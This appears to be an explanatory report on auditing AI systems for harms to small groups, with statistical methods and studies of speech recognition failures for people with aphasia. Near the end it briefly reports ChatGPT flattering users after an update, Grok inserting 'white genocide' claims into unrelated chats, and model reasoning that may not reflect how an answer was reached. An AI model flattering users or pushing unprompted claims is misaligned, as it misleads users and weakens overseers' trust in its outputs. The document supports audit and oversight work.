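Both methods suggest that the system does worse for this group, but they differ on whether the difference is likely to be large. Under the model, the probability that the group's rate is above 5% is 88%, but the probability that it is above 10% is only 6%. Testing 30 groups of this size rather than one would raise the chance of at least one such result from 1.6% to 38%, even if every true rate were 5%.

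*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi et al., NeurIPS 2025) proposes comparing a group's rate of some outcome with everyone else's, using a test suited to the group's size. If the group and the rest of the population each have at least 30 people with the outcome and 30 without it, the auditor uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian calculation that starts from a uniform prior and flags the group if the 95% interval for the difference in rates excludes zero.

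Ferrara and colleagues tried their new test on the census data and on COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Many audits flag any gap of more than ten points. When the researchers split the COMPAS data at random 20 times, that rule flagged one small group in about half the splits. The new test found no significant difference for that group in any of the 20. In large groups, it could also detect gaps of less than ten points.

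The method also shows when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If 30% of the whole population gets an unfavourable decision, a group of ten needs at least six unfavourable decisions to be flagged. If 90% does, a group with fewer than 35 members cannot be flagged, even if every member gets an unfavourable decision.

The uniform prior causes the opposite problem when errors are rare. It treats an error rate of 50% as being as likely as one of 5%, so it raises the estimate for the agency's four errors in 20 from 20% to 23%. At an overall rate of 5%, the test would flag a group of 20 with three or more errors, which happens by chance 7.5% of the time. The intended limit for wrongly flagging a high error rate is 2.5%. A single error would be enough to flag a group of four. Ferrara and colleagues allow auditors to use prior knowledge instead, and a prior centred near 5% would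 reduce these false alarms, though using one is itself a form of shrinkage.

### Learning from people who share a trait

The agency's overall error rate is a crude prediction of the rate for claimants who use a voice aid. The agency could make a better prediction from the rates for groups that share some of these claimants' traits. Several methods for evaluating AI systems do this for *intersectional* groups, which are defined by two or more traits (for example, Hispanic women over 80).

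Herlihy and colleagues' *structured regression* predicts a group's rate by adding up effects for each trait, such as being over 80, and for facts about the group, such as its average number of previous hospital visits. It also includes a separate effect for each exact combination of traits, so a group's estimate can differ from the sum of its other effects. A penalty keeps an effect at zero unless it improves the fit enough. With no penalty, the method returns the raw rates, and with a very heavy one it gives every group the same rate. The auditor chooses the penalty that gives the best predictions on data held back from the calculation.

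They tested structured regression on US hospital records of patients with diabetes, using a model they had trained to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They treated the rates in the full data, 73,988 admissions, as the true rates. They then drew samples of 5,000 and divided each into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and one had six. Structured regression was much more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate at least as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more data, so a sample of 20 becomes roughly as informative as one of 31.

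Simpler shrinkage formulas that use no information about traits did about as well on average. The regression's main advantages are that it provides intervals and can show which traits matter. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in the true positive rate, but they conclude that the samples were too small to tell whether the model treated everyone equally.

They also reanalysed the error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated each recording as independent, they found evidence that particular combinations of race and gender had effects beyond those of race and gender separately. That evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's recordings first.

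Foulds and colleagues use a related model, a *hierarchical logistic regression*. It predicts each group's chance of an outcome from its traits, then adjusts the prediction if the group's own data justify it. With 1% of the census data, the model reduced the average error in their fairness measure from 2.1 to 0.34, so the ratio was wrong by a factor of about 1.4 instead of eight. With 1% of the COMPAS data, the error fell less, from 0.54 to 0.39, and a poorly suited model did worse than the raw rates. They had no independent record of the true values, so they measured error against the median of all the models' estimates on the full data.

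Many AI systems give each person a score and act only if it passes a threshold. In a group of 20 healthy patients, perhaps one will have a risk score high enough for a false alarm, which is too few to estimate the group's false alarm rate reliably. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) use every score in a group, along with data from similar groups, to model how the group's scores are distributed. They then calculate the share that would pass the threshold.

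Miller and colleagues tested this method on simulated heart-disease scores for five million people and on real records of patients with diabetes. Its estimates were usually more accurate than raw rates, especially in the smallest groups. But they were less accurate than raw rates when the scores depended on combinations of traits and the model allowed only for separate effects. Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the model predicts scores it has not seen, and using the raw rates if it predicts them badly. This check will be weak for a group with only a few scores. The method's intervals also tend to be too narrow, and Herlihy and colleagues found that they excluded the true value much more often than they should. The method can't be used for speech recognition errors, which don't come from comparing a score with a threshold.

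### Learning from other customers

Other organisations probably use the same transcription software as the benefits agency. If 15 agencies have each checked 20 claimants with a voice aid, together they have data on 300. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for combining such results without sharing individual records. Each agency shares only the number of people in each group, the group's error rate and an estimate of the variance.

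SureMap treats a group's error rate as the sum of an overall effect, an effect for each trait and an effect specific to the group. It assumes that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution, and estimates from the data how widely each one varies. It does this with *Stein's unbiased risk estimate*, a formula that gauges how accurate a set of estimates is without knowing the true rates. The auditor therefore doesn't have to hold back any of her scarce data for testing.

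To test the method, Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then evaluated it in 50 other states and territories, treating each as a separate customer. With a tenth of the data, sharing results halved the error of a typical customer's estimates compared with raw rates, and it improved the estimates for 48 of the 50. In a test with speech recordings divided among 20 artificial customers, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every customer. Using data from one other customer was enough to outperform the methods that used no data from other customers.

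To score the estimates, Khodak and colleagues needed to know each group's true error rate, so they left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data. The test therefore doesn't show how well SureMap works for groups that small. Most of the benefit came from overall effects and the effects of single traits, so the method may help less when a system fails only people with a particular combination of traits.

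### Using decisions nobody has checked

An agency may have labels for 20 interviews but transcripts of hundreds more. Ji and colleagues use the unlabelled cases when the AI system gives a probability that each decision is correct. If decisions given a 90% probability are correct nine times out of ten, the auditor can estimate a group's accuracy from the probabilities alone. Many systems are overconfident, so Ji and colleagues use the labelled cases to correct the probabilities for each group, drawing on data from other groups when a group has few labels.

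They report consistently smaller errors across several datasets, with as few as ten labelled cases in total. The correction could still be wrong for a particular group. They prove that the average error in the estimated gap can't exceed the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors, but an auditor with three labels from a group is unlikely to find out how large that group's calibration error is.

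Kawano and colleagues start with a technique called *prediction-powered inference*, which can use predictions from any source, including another AI model:

**estimate = average prediction for everyone + average error of the predictions in the labelled sample**

Suppose the agency has interviewed 100 claimants with a voice aid, and an AI checker finds errors in 12 of the transcripts. Staff check a random 20 and find errors in four, three of which the checker also flagged. The checker flagged 15% of this sample, five points below the 20% that staff found, so the agency adds five points to the checker's overall rate of 12% and estimates that 17% of all the transcripts contain errors. This is lower than the 20% staff found because, judging by the checker's results, the sample happened to include more than its share of transcripts with errors.

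A poor checker can make the estimate worse, so Kawano and colleagues use a version that relies less on predictions that don't match the labels. They then shrink each group's result towards a rate predicted from the group's average score. Their final version also uses categories, so that each group's estimate is influenced most by other groups in the same category.

They tested these steps on Microsoft's phi-4 language model, using 9,324 questions of 34 types. They labelled 10% of the questions, about 27 of each type, and compared the estimates with phi-4's accuracy on all of them. The predictions came either from the answers of an older model that specialised in mathematics or from the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

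| Method | Predictions from the mathematics model | Predictions from past difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, no tuning | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Tuned, then shrunk | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Tuned, then shrunk using categories | 7.2 | 5.9 |

With good predictions, the full method reduced the error from 8.2 points to 5.9, which would otherwise take almost twice as many labels. Shrinking the raw rates towards a single average barely helped, presumably because phi-4's accuracy varies so much between types of question that the overall average is a poor guide to any one of them. The quality of the predictions mattered more than the shrinkage.

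The second test used the chatbot satisfaction ratings, which Kawano and colleagues divided into 63 combinations of chatbot and type of conversation. In one sample, the method cut the average width of the 95% interval from 15 points to 7, on a scale of 1 to 100, for the quarter of combinations with the least precise raw estimates. The method helped these combinations most, and they also had the lowest satisfaction. But neither test divided people into demographic groups, and even in the second, the average combination had 108 labels.

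An auditor also has to choose between these methods without knowing the true rates. One way is to hold back some labels and see which method predicts them best. This overstates every method's error, because the held-back labels are themselves a small, noisy sample. In the satisfaction data, it overstated the chosen method's error by a factor of four. Kawano and colleagues derive a correction that reduced the overstatement to 7%.

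### Hiding a group that really is different

The most serious objection to shrinkage is that it can conceal the harm an auditor is looking for. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is. In Herlihy and colleagues' speech data, Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and structured regression moved both rates towards the average.

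Suppose the true error rate for claimants with a voice aid is 20%. Starting from a predicted rate of 5% with a standard deviation of two points, the agency would have to check about 240 of them before its estimate was likely to reach even 15%. If the group had only 300 members, the agency would have to check about 130, because they would make up a large part of the group.

Shrinkage can also change which group looks worst. If 36 of 400 claimants with a strong regional accent have an error, their raw rate is 9% and their adjusted rate is about 8%. That is higher than the adjusted rate for claimants with a voice aid, which shrank from 20% to 7%. An agency that investigated groups in order of adjusted rate would start with the accent group, which is larger.

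Average accuracy is a poor measure of this danger, because a method can score well by being right about the many ordinary groups and wrong about the exceptional one. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes a more relevant test, based on simulated clinical trials in which a drug works in general but not in one subgroup. The test counts how often the subgroup with the worst estimated effect is the one in which the drug fails. Before choosing a method, an auditor could run the same kind of test on simulated data that includes a group with a known high error rate.

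One possible response is to shrink estimates less aggressively. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) uses simulated educational test results to compare a method that pulls every estimate strongly towards the average with an adaptive one. The table shows the average error, in score points, when groups truly differed.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Strong shrinkage | Adaptive method |
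|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 10 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| 4 to 10 | 8 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 11 to 30 | 15 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| More than 30 | 14 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The adaptive method was better for groups of more than ten people, but for the smallest groups its errors were more than twice as large as those from heavy shrinkage. Heavy shrinkage was bound to do well there because the simulation gave the tiny groups true averages close to the overall average. According to the paper, the same result would not be expected if those groups really differed from the average, which is the situation that matters for finding hidden harm.

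A better prediction addresses the objection more directly. If the agency knows that long pauses cause errors and that people with a voice aid pause often, a regression might predict an error rate of 15% for them. The raw 20% would then shrink to about 15% instead of 7%. This works only if the agency has data on pauses and pauses cause the same errors in other groups. If the software fails because it can't process a synthetic voice, and no other group uses one, the agency can't detect the problem from other groups' data and needs more data from the group itself.

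The agency could also allow for a few groups with error rates far from the average. Such groups are almost impossible under a normal distribution but more likely under one with *heavier tails*. For example, the agency could assume that 95% of groups vary around 5% as before, and that the other 5% are exceptions whose error rate could be anything from 0% to 50%. A group with four errors in 20 would then have about a 21% probability of being an exception, and its estimated error rate would rise from 7% to 10%. A group with 80 errors in 400 would almost certainly be an exception, and its estimate would stay at 20% instead of shrinking to 17%.

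Heavier tails therefore help most when the group already has a fair amount of data. For a group of 20 people, the estimate depends heavily on how common the agency assumes exceptions are. If it assumes 1% instead of 5%, the estimate is only about 8%. Data from a few dozen small groups can't show which assumption is right, so the agency would have to choose one based on experience with similar systems.

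A simpler safeguard is to limit how far an estimate can move from the raw rate. If the limit is one standard error, or 4.9 points for a group of 20, the estimate for claimants with a voice aid can't fall below about 15%. Groups with moderate raw rates would still get most of the benefit of shrinkage, but the limit would also keep estimates high for some groups whose raw rates were high only by chance.

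Whatever method the agency uses, it can publish the raw and adjusted figures together. For claimants with a voice aid, it would report four errors in 20, a raw rate of 20% with a 95% interval of 6% to 44%, and an adjusted rate of 7%. It should also state the overall rate and the assumed standard deviation between groups, which is two points here. On its own, the adjusted figure would look the same as a 7% rate measured in thousands of people. With the counts and assumptions, a reader who thinks the standard deviation is five points can redo the calculation and get 13%.

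## Testing the system on a group the data leave out

Shrinkage can improve an estimate based on 20 people, but it can't help if no dataset includes the group or records who belongs to it. The auditor then has to create the data, by running the system on members of the group or by writing test cases about them.

Random sampling takes too long to find enough people from a small group. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) put the share of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, at 0.06% of the population. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 people would include about six with aphasia.

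### Over-sampling and sample size

*Over-sampling* means deliberately testing more people from a group than its share of the population. The benefits agency would have to test about 46,000 randomly chosen claimants to reach 185 who stammer. If it knows who stammers, it can select 185 directly. It must weight the results before quoting an overall rate. If 185 claimants who stammer have an error rate of 10% and 815 others have a rate of 5%, the rate in the whole sample is 5.9%, but the rate among all claimants is 5.0%.

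Recruitment can bias the sample, because the people who are easiest to find may not be typical. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, on people with dysarthria, a condition that slurs speech. The *word error rate* is the number of words the system changes, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of words spoken. This rate averaged about 11% for the mildest cases and 68% for the most severe. An auditor who recruited only people with mild dysarthria would miss the much higher error rates in severe cases.

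The number of people needed depends on the ordinary error rate, *p*₀, and the higher rate the auditor wants to be able to detect, *p*₁:

**people needed = (1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²**

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives (0.427 + 0.252)² ÷ 0.05², or about 185 people. The auditor would expect nine errors at the ordinary rate and 18 or 19 at the doubled rate, and she would raise the alarm if she found 16 or more.

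The formula is an approximation, and the exact power with a threshold of 16 is 76%. The 5% level also covers unusually low error rates. If she cares only about high ones, she can lower the threshold to 15, which gives 84% power and a 4.6% chance of a false alarm.

| Group's true error rate | People needed if the ordinary rate is known to be 5% | People needed in each group if she must also measure the ordinary rate |
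|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 670 | 1,470 |
| 10% | 185 | 435 |
| 15% | 53 | 140 |
| 20% | 26 | 76 |

A test of 26 people can therefore detect a fourfold error rate, but it will usually miss a doubled one.

### When the whole community is smaller

If the group has only 300 members, testing about 115 of them is enough to tell whether the rate among those 300 is 10% rather than 5%. If it has 60 members, the auditor can try to test everyone. If the system fails six of the 60, the error rate in that test is 10%, with no sampling error. But the result covers only those 60 people, and the system may treat them differently next time.

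She could instead test each person several times, though repeats count for less than tests of new people. The usual adjustment is

**equivalent number of people = people × tests each ÷ (1 + (tests each − 1) × correlation)**

The correlation is 0 if two results from the same person are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if they are always the same. With 60 people, ten tests each and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 tests give about as much information as testing 109 people once each. Unlimited repeats would raise that to only 120 people, so she could never reach 185 by retesting the same 60.

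Testing each person several times shows how the errors are distributed. In a group of 60, an error rate of 10% could mean that the system fails everyone one time in ten, or that it never fails 54 people and fails the other six every time, so those six can't use it at all.

In the extreme case, all the tests come from one person. *Case Report* describes a speech recogniser built for a 34-year-old woman with severe dysarthria and aphasia. In 936 test recordings, it identified 73% of her words, compared with 57% for rehabilitation professionals who knew her. The result is precise for her, but it is weak evidence of how well the same approach would work for anyone else.

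*Supporting SENCOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) has the same limit with SENĆOŦEN, an Indigenous language of western Canada. Its four hours of recordings, including about 800 test utterances, all come from one speaker. About 57% of the words in the test did not appear in the training recordings, so the test is demanding on vocabulary, but it can't show how well the system would recognize other speakers.

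*AfriBED* (2026), a set of speech recordings in African languages, avoids this problem by design. It recruited four groups of speakers (native men, native women, non-native men and non-native women), and at least three people read each block of 50 sentences. An auditor can therefore check whether the system handles a sentence badly for every speaker or only for one.

### Speech recognition for people with aphasia

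*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Whisper invents text when it transcribes people with aphasia. The test used 13,140 clips of about a sentence each, cut from interviews with 437 people in AphasiaBank, a research archive. Of these clips, 5,335 were from people with aphasia and the rest were from people without it.

The researchers ran the clips through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the person had said. They then checked those clips by hand. This method misses any invention that is identical in both runs.

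Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others, 187 clips in all. The researchers judged the invented text harmful in 38% of those transcripts. In one, Whisper added a passage about killing people to a speaker's account of a boy and an umbrella. Invented text was more common in clips with long silences, and silence made up 41% of the average clip from people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the comparison group.

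The difference between 1.7% and 1.2% has a reported p-value of 0.019, which is roughly what a test that treats all the clips as independent would give. But each person supplied about 30 clips, and a correlation of only 0.02 between clips from the same person would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

A follow-up study by the same team (Mei and colleagues) accounted for repeated recordings of each person. It used recordings of 321 people with aphasia and 216 without, from the same archive, and tested six commercial systems in October 2023. Every system's word error rate was six to ten percentage points higher for people with aphasia. The researchers confirmed invented text in 56 transcripts, all from Whisper, and 53 of these were of people with aphasia. People with aphasia supplied 70% of the recordings, so about 39 of the 56 transcripts would be expected to be theirs if aphasia made no difference.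 Aphasia was still associated with invented text after the analysis adjusted for silences and background noise.

The average for aphasia also hid large differences between its types. The table shows word error rates averaged over the six systems.

| Type of aphasia | People tested | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anomic (mildest) | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | 19 | 17.8% |
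| Broca's | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global (most severe) | 12 | 30.5% |

Whisper ranked third of the six systems for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia. The global group had only 12 people, so Whisper's ranking for that group could easily change with a different sample.

These results come from old software. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12, nine of them from people with aphasia. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a modified version of Whisper that invented no harmful text on the study's problem recordings, though it got stuck repeating words in ten of them.

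But the underlying fault persisted in a later version. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

More data from the group can reduce ordinary errors. For *SONIVA database*, Sanguedolce, Price and colleagues (2026) collected and transcribed picture descriptions from 571 stroke survivors. After they trained a medium-sized version of Whisper on most of these recordings, its word error rate on the test recordings fell from 43.6% to 21.9%.

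Auditors can rerun a dedicated test set on each new product, and the results can put a harm on record before anyone complains. The AI Incident Database includes a news report about Koenecke and colleagues' findings.

### Who decides what counts as an error

A test set needs correct answers, and members of the group may disagree with outsiders about what those are. People with aphasia often repeat words or start a word and abandon it, and a transcript can keep these repetitions and false starts or leave them out. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia which they preferred, and all six chose the most heavily edited version, which they considered closest to what they had meant to say.

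Their preference affects which product looks best. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's system when the researchers edited the transcripts lightly, but Amazon's did significantly better under the standard the six people preferred. Six is a small number, and some people in the wider discussions thought word-for-word transcripts could help them track their progress in speech therapy.

Automatic scoring can also miss errors that people notice. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) had people judge 2,400 language model outputs for misgendering, which means referring to someone as the wrong gender. The automatic tests focus on pronouns, but the human judges found many other forms of misgendering.

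A panel of human judges can also miss harms to a small group. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites evidence that demographic groups rate the same responses differently, and warns that a majority vote can erase minority views of harm. On a panel of five with one transgender judge, the other four can outvote her on every question about transgender people.

*ELR-1000* (2025) rates translations from endangered Indigenous languages of India on separate five-point scales for meaning, grammar, comprehensibility and cultural fit, and evaluators have to explain their scores. An accurate but offensive translation then gets a low score for cultural fit instead of a reasonable average.

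Existing data may also lack the labels an auditor needs. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), which developed labelling guidelines with people who stutter, notes that the largest public dataset of stuttered English has no transcripts. The dataset can't be used to measure transcription errors until someone transcribes it.

Some communities have good reasons not to supply recordings. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) describes interviews in which transgender and non-binary users of voice assistants said they distrusted the developers and disliked the idea of being visible to them. An open call for volunteers may therefore bring in few people unless the community controls the recordings.

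Members of the group may also choose to test something other than the system's answers. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop run by the community organisation Queer in AI, where participants examined systems at every stage, from the decision to build them to their evaluation by developers. One case was a free chatbot that targets advertisements using what people disclose about their identity and mental health. Its answers could all be harmless, so a test set of questions and answers would miss the problem.

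### Changing only the group marker

For systems that read text, an auditor can run a *paired test* without recruiting anyone from the group. She gives the system the same case twice and changes only the words that identify the group.

Suppose the benefits agency has an AI system that recommends whether to grant a claim. The auditor submits 500 claims, then resubmits them with a line saying that the claimant stammers. The recommendation changes in 20 pairs. In 15 of them, the system recommends refusing only the version with the extra line, and in five it recommends refusing only the version without it. If the line had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Differences between claimants can't explain the result, because the auditor compares each claim with itself.

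*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses this design for medical advice. It presents each case under eight identities (four races by two sexes) and keeps every other word the same. It also fixes the random seed, so that ordinary variation in a model's answers is less likely to look like bias. One condition states the patient's race and sex, and another gives only a name. The name-only condition is closer to situations where nobody states the patient's race or sex, but a model may not infer the intended identity from the name.

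Adding any detail to a prompt might change the answer. *Unequal Voices* (2025) therefore compares three versions of a prompt, with no identity, a non-queer identity and a queer identity. In the benefits example, the auditor could add a line saying the claimant is left-handed. If that changed as many decisions in the same direction as mentioning a stammer did, the problem would not be specific to stammering.

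Paired tests can also examine combinations that are too rare to study in existing data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests whether labeling someone both poor and Dalit (a member of a historically oppressed Indian caste) changes a model's answers by more or less than the two labels do separately. Its main set of fictional people included too few poor Dalits to show this. For comparison, it measures the same kind of effect for small changes in age and class, where little interaction is expected.

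Large paired tests have found differences in medical advice. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* collected 136,000 answers from ten models about patients described in 34 ways. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 50% higher for Black transgender women than for the control group, and 44% higher for Black transgender men.

The method assumes that the right answer is the same for both versions, which isn't always true in medicine. For *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) worked with specialist clinicians to write 38 prompts. Of these, 34 formed pairs with and without an LGBTQIA+ identity, and the researchers noted whether the identity should affect care. The other four had no realistic counterpart. One asked whether testosterone would make a transgender man infertile.

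Medically trained reviewers then judged answers from the May 2024 versions of four models. Depending on the model, 43–62% of answers were inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47–65% when it did not. These rates show no sign of bias against LGBTQIA+ patients, but the test was too small to rule it out. With 13 inappropriate answers out of 21, for instance, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 82%.

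The reviewers found more severe bias in answers to the LGBTQIA+ prompts, which a comparison of error rates alone would not have shown. The transgender man does not produce sperm, but one model told him that he could freeze it. Another suggested considering COVID-19 in a man with a runny nose and a cough "especially given" his history of male partners.

A written label also doesn't reproduce everything that makes a group different. Adding "I am deaf" to a fluent English message does not test how a chatbot handles the writing of someone whose first language is a sign language. Speech is even harder to test, because an auditor can't remove a stammer from a recording without changing anything else. She can, however, alter one feature at a time. When Mei and colleagues made small edits such as adding silence, Whisper invented text in 85 edited recordings of people with aphasia and 65 edited recordings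 of the comparison group.

### Synthetic test data

When real cases are scarce, software can generate artificial ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called *3S* for data in tables, such as medical or financial records. The method trains a generator on the real test set, uses it to produce many artificial records from a chosen group, and measures the system's accuracy on those records.

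Like shrinkage, the generator fills gaps in the group's data with patterns from everyone else, so it adds no new facts about the group. For groups defined by two traits, 3S's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points, compared with 20.3 for estimates from real test data alone. That comparison left out combinations with fewer than 100 real cases.

The estimates were more accurate for some groups than for others. In a test on five racial groups, the estimate for a group with 9% of the records was off by 17.6 points on average, while the estimates for two groups with about 1% each were off by only about one point. Without a large set of real records, an auditor could not have known which estimate was inaccurate.

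Artificial records can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the agency has records of ten claimants with a voice aid, one of them with an error. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. If a generator turns these into 1,000 records with 100 errors, a standard calculation gives an interval of 8% to 12%, but the evidence still comes from ten people. To reduce this problem, van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and measure how much their estimates disagree. When there were fewer than ten real cases, the intervals were so wide that the team recommends collecting more data.

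A generator also can't reveal a failure that nothing in its training data reflects. If the agency trains one only on recordings of natural voices, the generator might produce a thousand fluent recordings labelled "voice aid", and the software could pass them all.

Building a known difficulty into the data does not solve this. *AphaVoice* (2026) trains a speech generator to imitate people with aphasia and aims for a word error rate of 38%, the average in earlier research. If a recogniser gets about 38% of the words wrong, that mostly confirms the generator met its target. Another dataset, LibriStutter, adds artificial stutters to recordings of fluent speakers, so it can test a system only on the kinds of stutter its designers thought to add.

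Synthetic data is more useful once real tests have identified a fault. If tests with members of the group show that the software cuts them off after a three-second pause, the agency can add such pauses to ordinary recordings and rerun the test after every update without calling the same 60 people back each time.

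## Deciding whether a signal is a real harm

A flagged group or a handful of alarming reports is only a reason to investigate. Investigators must then find out what went wrong, whether the AI system caused it and how many people it affects. Health departments have decades of practice at this because residents regularly ask them why several neighbours have cancer. Their procedures suit small populations well, although they seldom find a cause. AI investigators have a large advantage over health departments because they can often reproduce the failure.

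### Checking the cases

*Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (Foster, Lavery and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current advice of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in three phases. First, a health department official talks to the person who raised the concern and records the cancers, places and dates. The department then compares the number of cases with the expected number and looks for a plausible environmental cause. If the results justify a full study, the department writes a formal case definition, specifying the type of cancer, population, area and period, before analysing anything further.

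For the benefits agency, a case might be a claimant who stammers and who lost a benefit in 2026 because the system garbled her answer. The investigator compares each report with this definition and removes duplicates, which are likely because people who want every responsible organisation to know about a fault have to tell each one separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients rarely pass reports on.

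Correcting a few reports can change the result for a small group. In the example used for the proportional reporting ratio, six of the agency's 200 complaints from claimants who stammer concerned garbled transcripts, which gave a ratio of 9.8. Suppose the investigator finds that one claimant complained twice and that a clerk misread another claimant's transcript, which was correct. That leaves four cases in 199 complaints, and the ratio falls to 6.6. But she hasn't yet checked the 30 matching complaints from everyone else. If a third of those also turn out to be clerks' mistakes, the ratio returns to 9.8.

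Checks like these removed many of the clusters flagged by EUROCAT, a network of European registries of birth defects. *Detection and investigation of temporal clusters of congenital anomaly in Europe* (Dolk, Loane and colleagues, 2015) describes seven years of automatic searches for defects that bunch together in time, which produced 126 new clusters. The registries attributed 28% to data problems such as duplicates and miscoding, and 8% to changes in prenatal diagnosis. Another 21% mixed defects too different to belong together, and the registries did not investigate 9%. The remaining 35% still looked unusual. Because the registries examined only the cases inside each cluster, their checks could not find clusters that errors had hidden.

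To confirm that the AI system was involved, the investigator needs the recording, the transcript and the agency's reasons for the refusal. She has to establish that the transcript misstated the claimant's answer, that the agency relied on the misstatement, and that it would otherwise have paid. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what she should request from the developer, including activity logs, the system's exact version and settings, and a record of recent changes. News-based incident databases contain almost none of this information.

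She should ask for the logs immediately, because companies delete them. Anthropic stores them for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, note that the EU's AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems, though the EU has deferred this duty. A claimant who complains only after losing an appeal may be too late under either limit.

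The investigator then looks for cases that nobody reported. Health departments search the state cancer registry instead of relying on residents' lists, which may be incomplete or may count a cancer that has spread as a new one. The agency could recheck every refusal that followed an interview with long pauses. It should check refusals of fluent claimants just as thoroughly, or the extra checking will itself create an apparent difference between the groups.

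### Making the system fail again

An investigator can run a claimant's recording through the transcription software again to see whether the error recurs. A doctor can't test a suspected carcinogen this way by exposing a patient to it a second time. If the software garbles the same answer ten times out of ten, chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. One credible report is then enough to show that the system can harm someone in this way, however small the group.

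A few complaints don't show how often the harm occurs or whether the group suffers more of it than others. Knowing the cause can help. Suppose the investigator suspects that long pauses cause the errors and has recordings from six complaints. She runs each recording through the system unchanged, then again with the pauses shortened. If all six originals fail and all six edited versions come out right, a split that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time if the editing made no difference. Claimants who stammer tend to pause more, so she has good reason to expect more errors for them, without relying on the number of complaints.

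She has to rerun the original recordings instead of using the transcripts that prompted the complaints. She chose those recordings because they had failed once, and an intermittent fault will often disappear on a second run whatever she does to the audio.

An intermittent fault is easy to miss. If it occurs in 5% of runs, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten runs, and an investigator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

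Reproduction often fails for reasons unrelated to whether the report is true, such as a change to the system. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 74,029 research papers on language technology. Among those that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the company has since marked for retirement, and a third used one that it has already shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version, and a claimant with a refusal letter is even less likely than a researcher to know it. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms collect only the model's name, while developers also need the version, the location and the product through which the person used it.

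Reversing a change to an AI system can also remove the evidence of its effects. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Once a company reverses such a change, an outsider who repeats the conversation will probably see nothing wrong, but could still learn what happened from a record of changes.

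Sometimes even the developer can't find a single cause. After an update led ChatGPT to flatter users, OpenAI said that several changes might have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. A model's written reasoning can suggest an explanation, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Personalisation is another obstacle because a chatbot may draw on a user's earlier conversations, so an investigator who types the same question into a new account is testing something different. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that identical prompts can get different answers in real users' sessions and through the API, the connection programmers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that chat products may have filters and instructions that the API lacks,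 and that companies often update models without announcing it. A better test uses the affected person's own account, with her consent. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT users upload their stored memories and custom instructions, then submit assigned prompts themselves.

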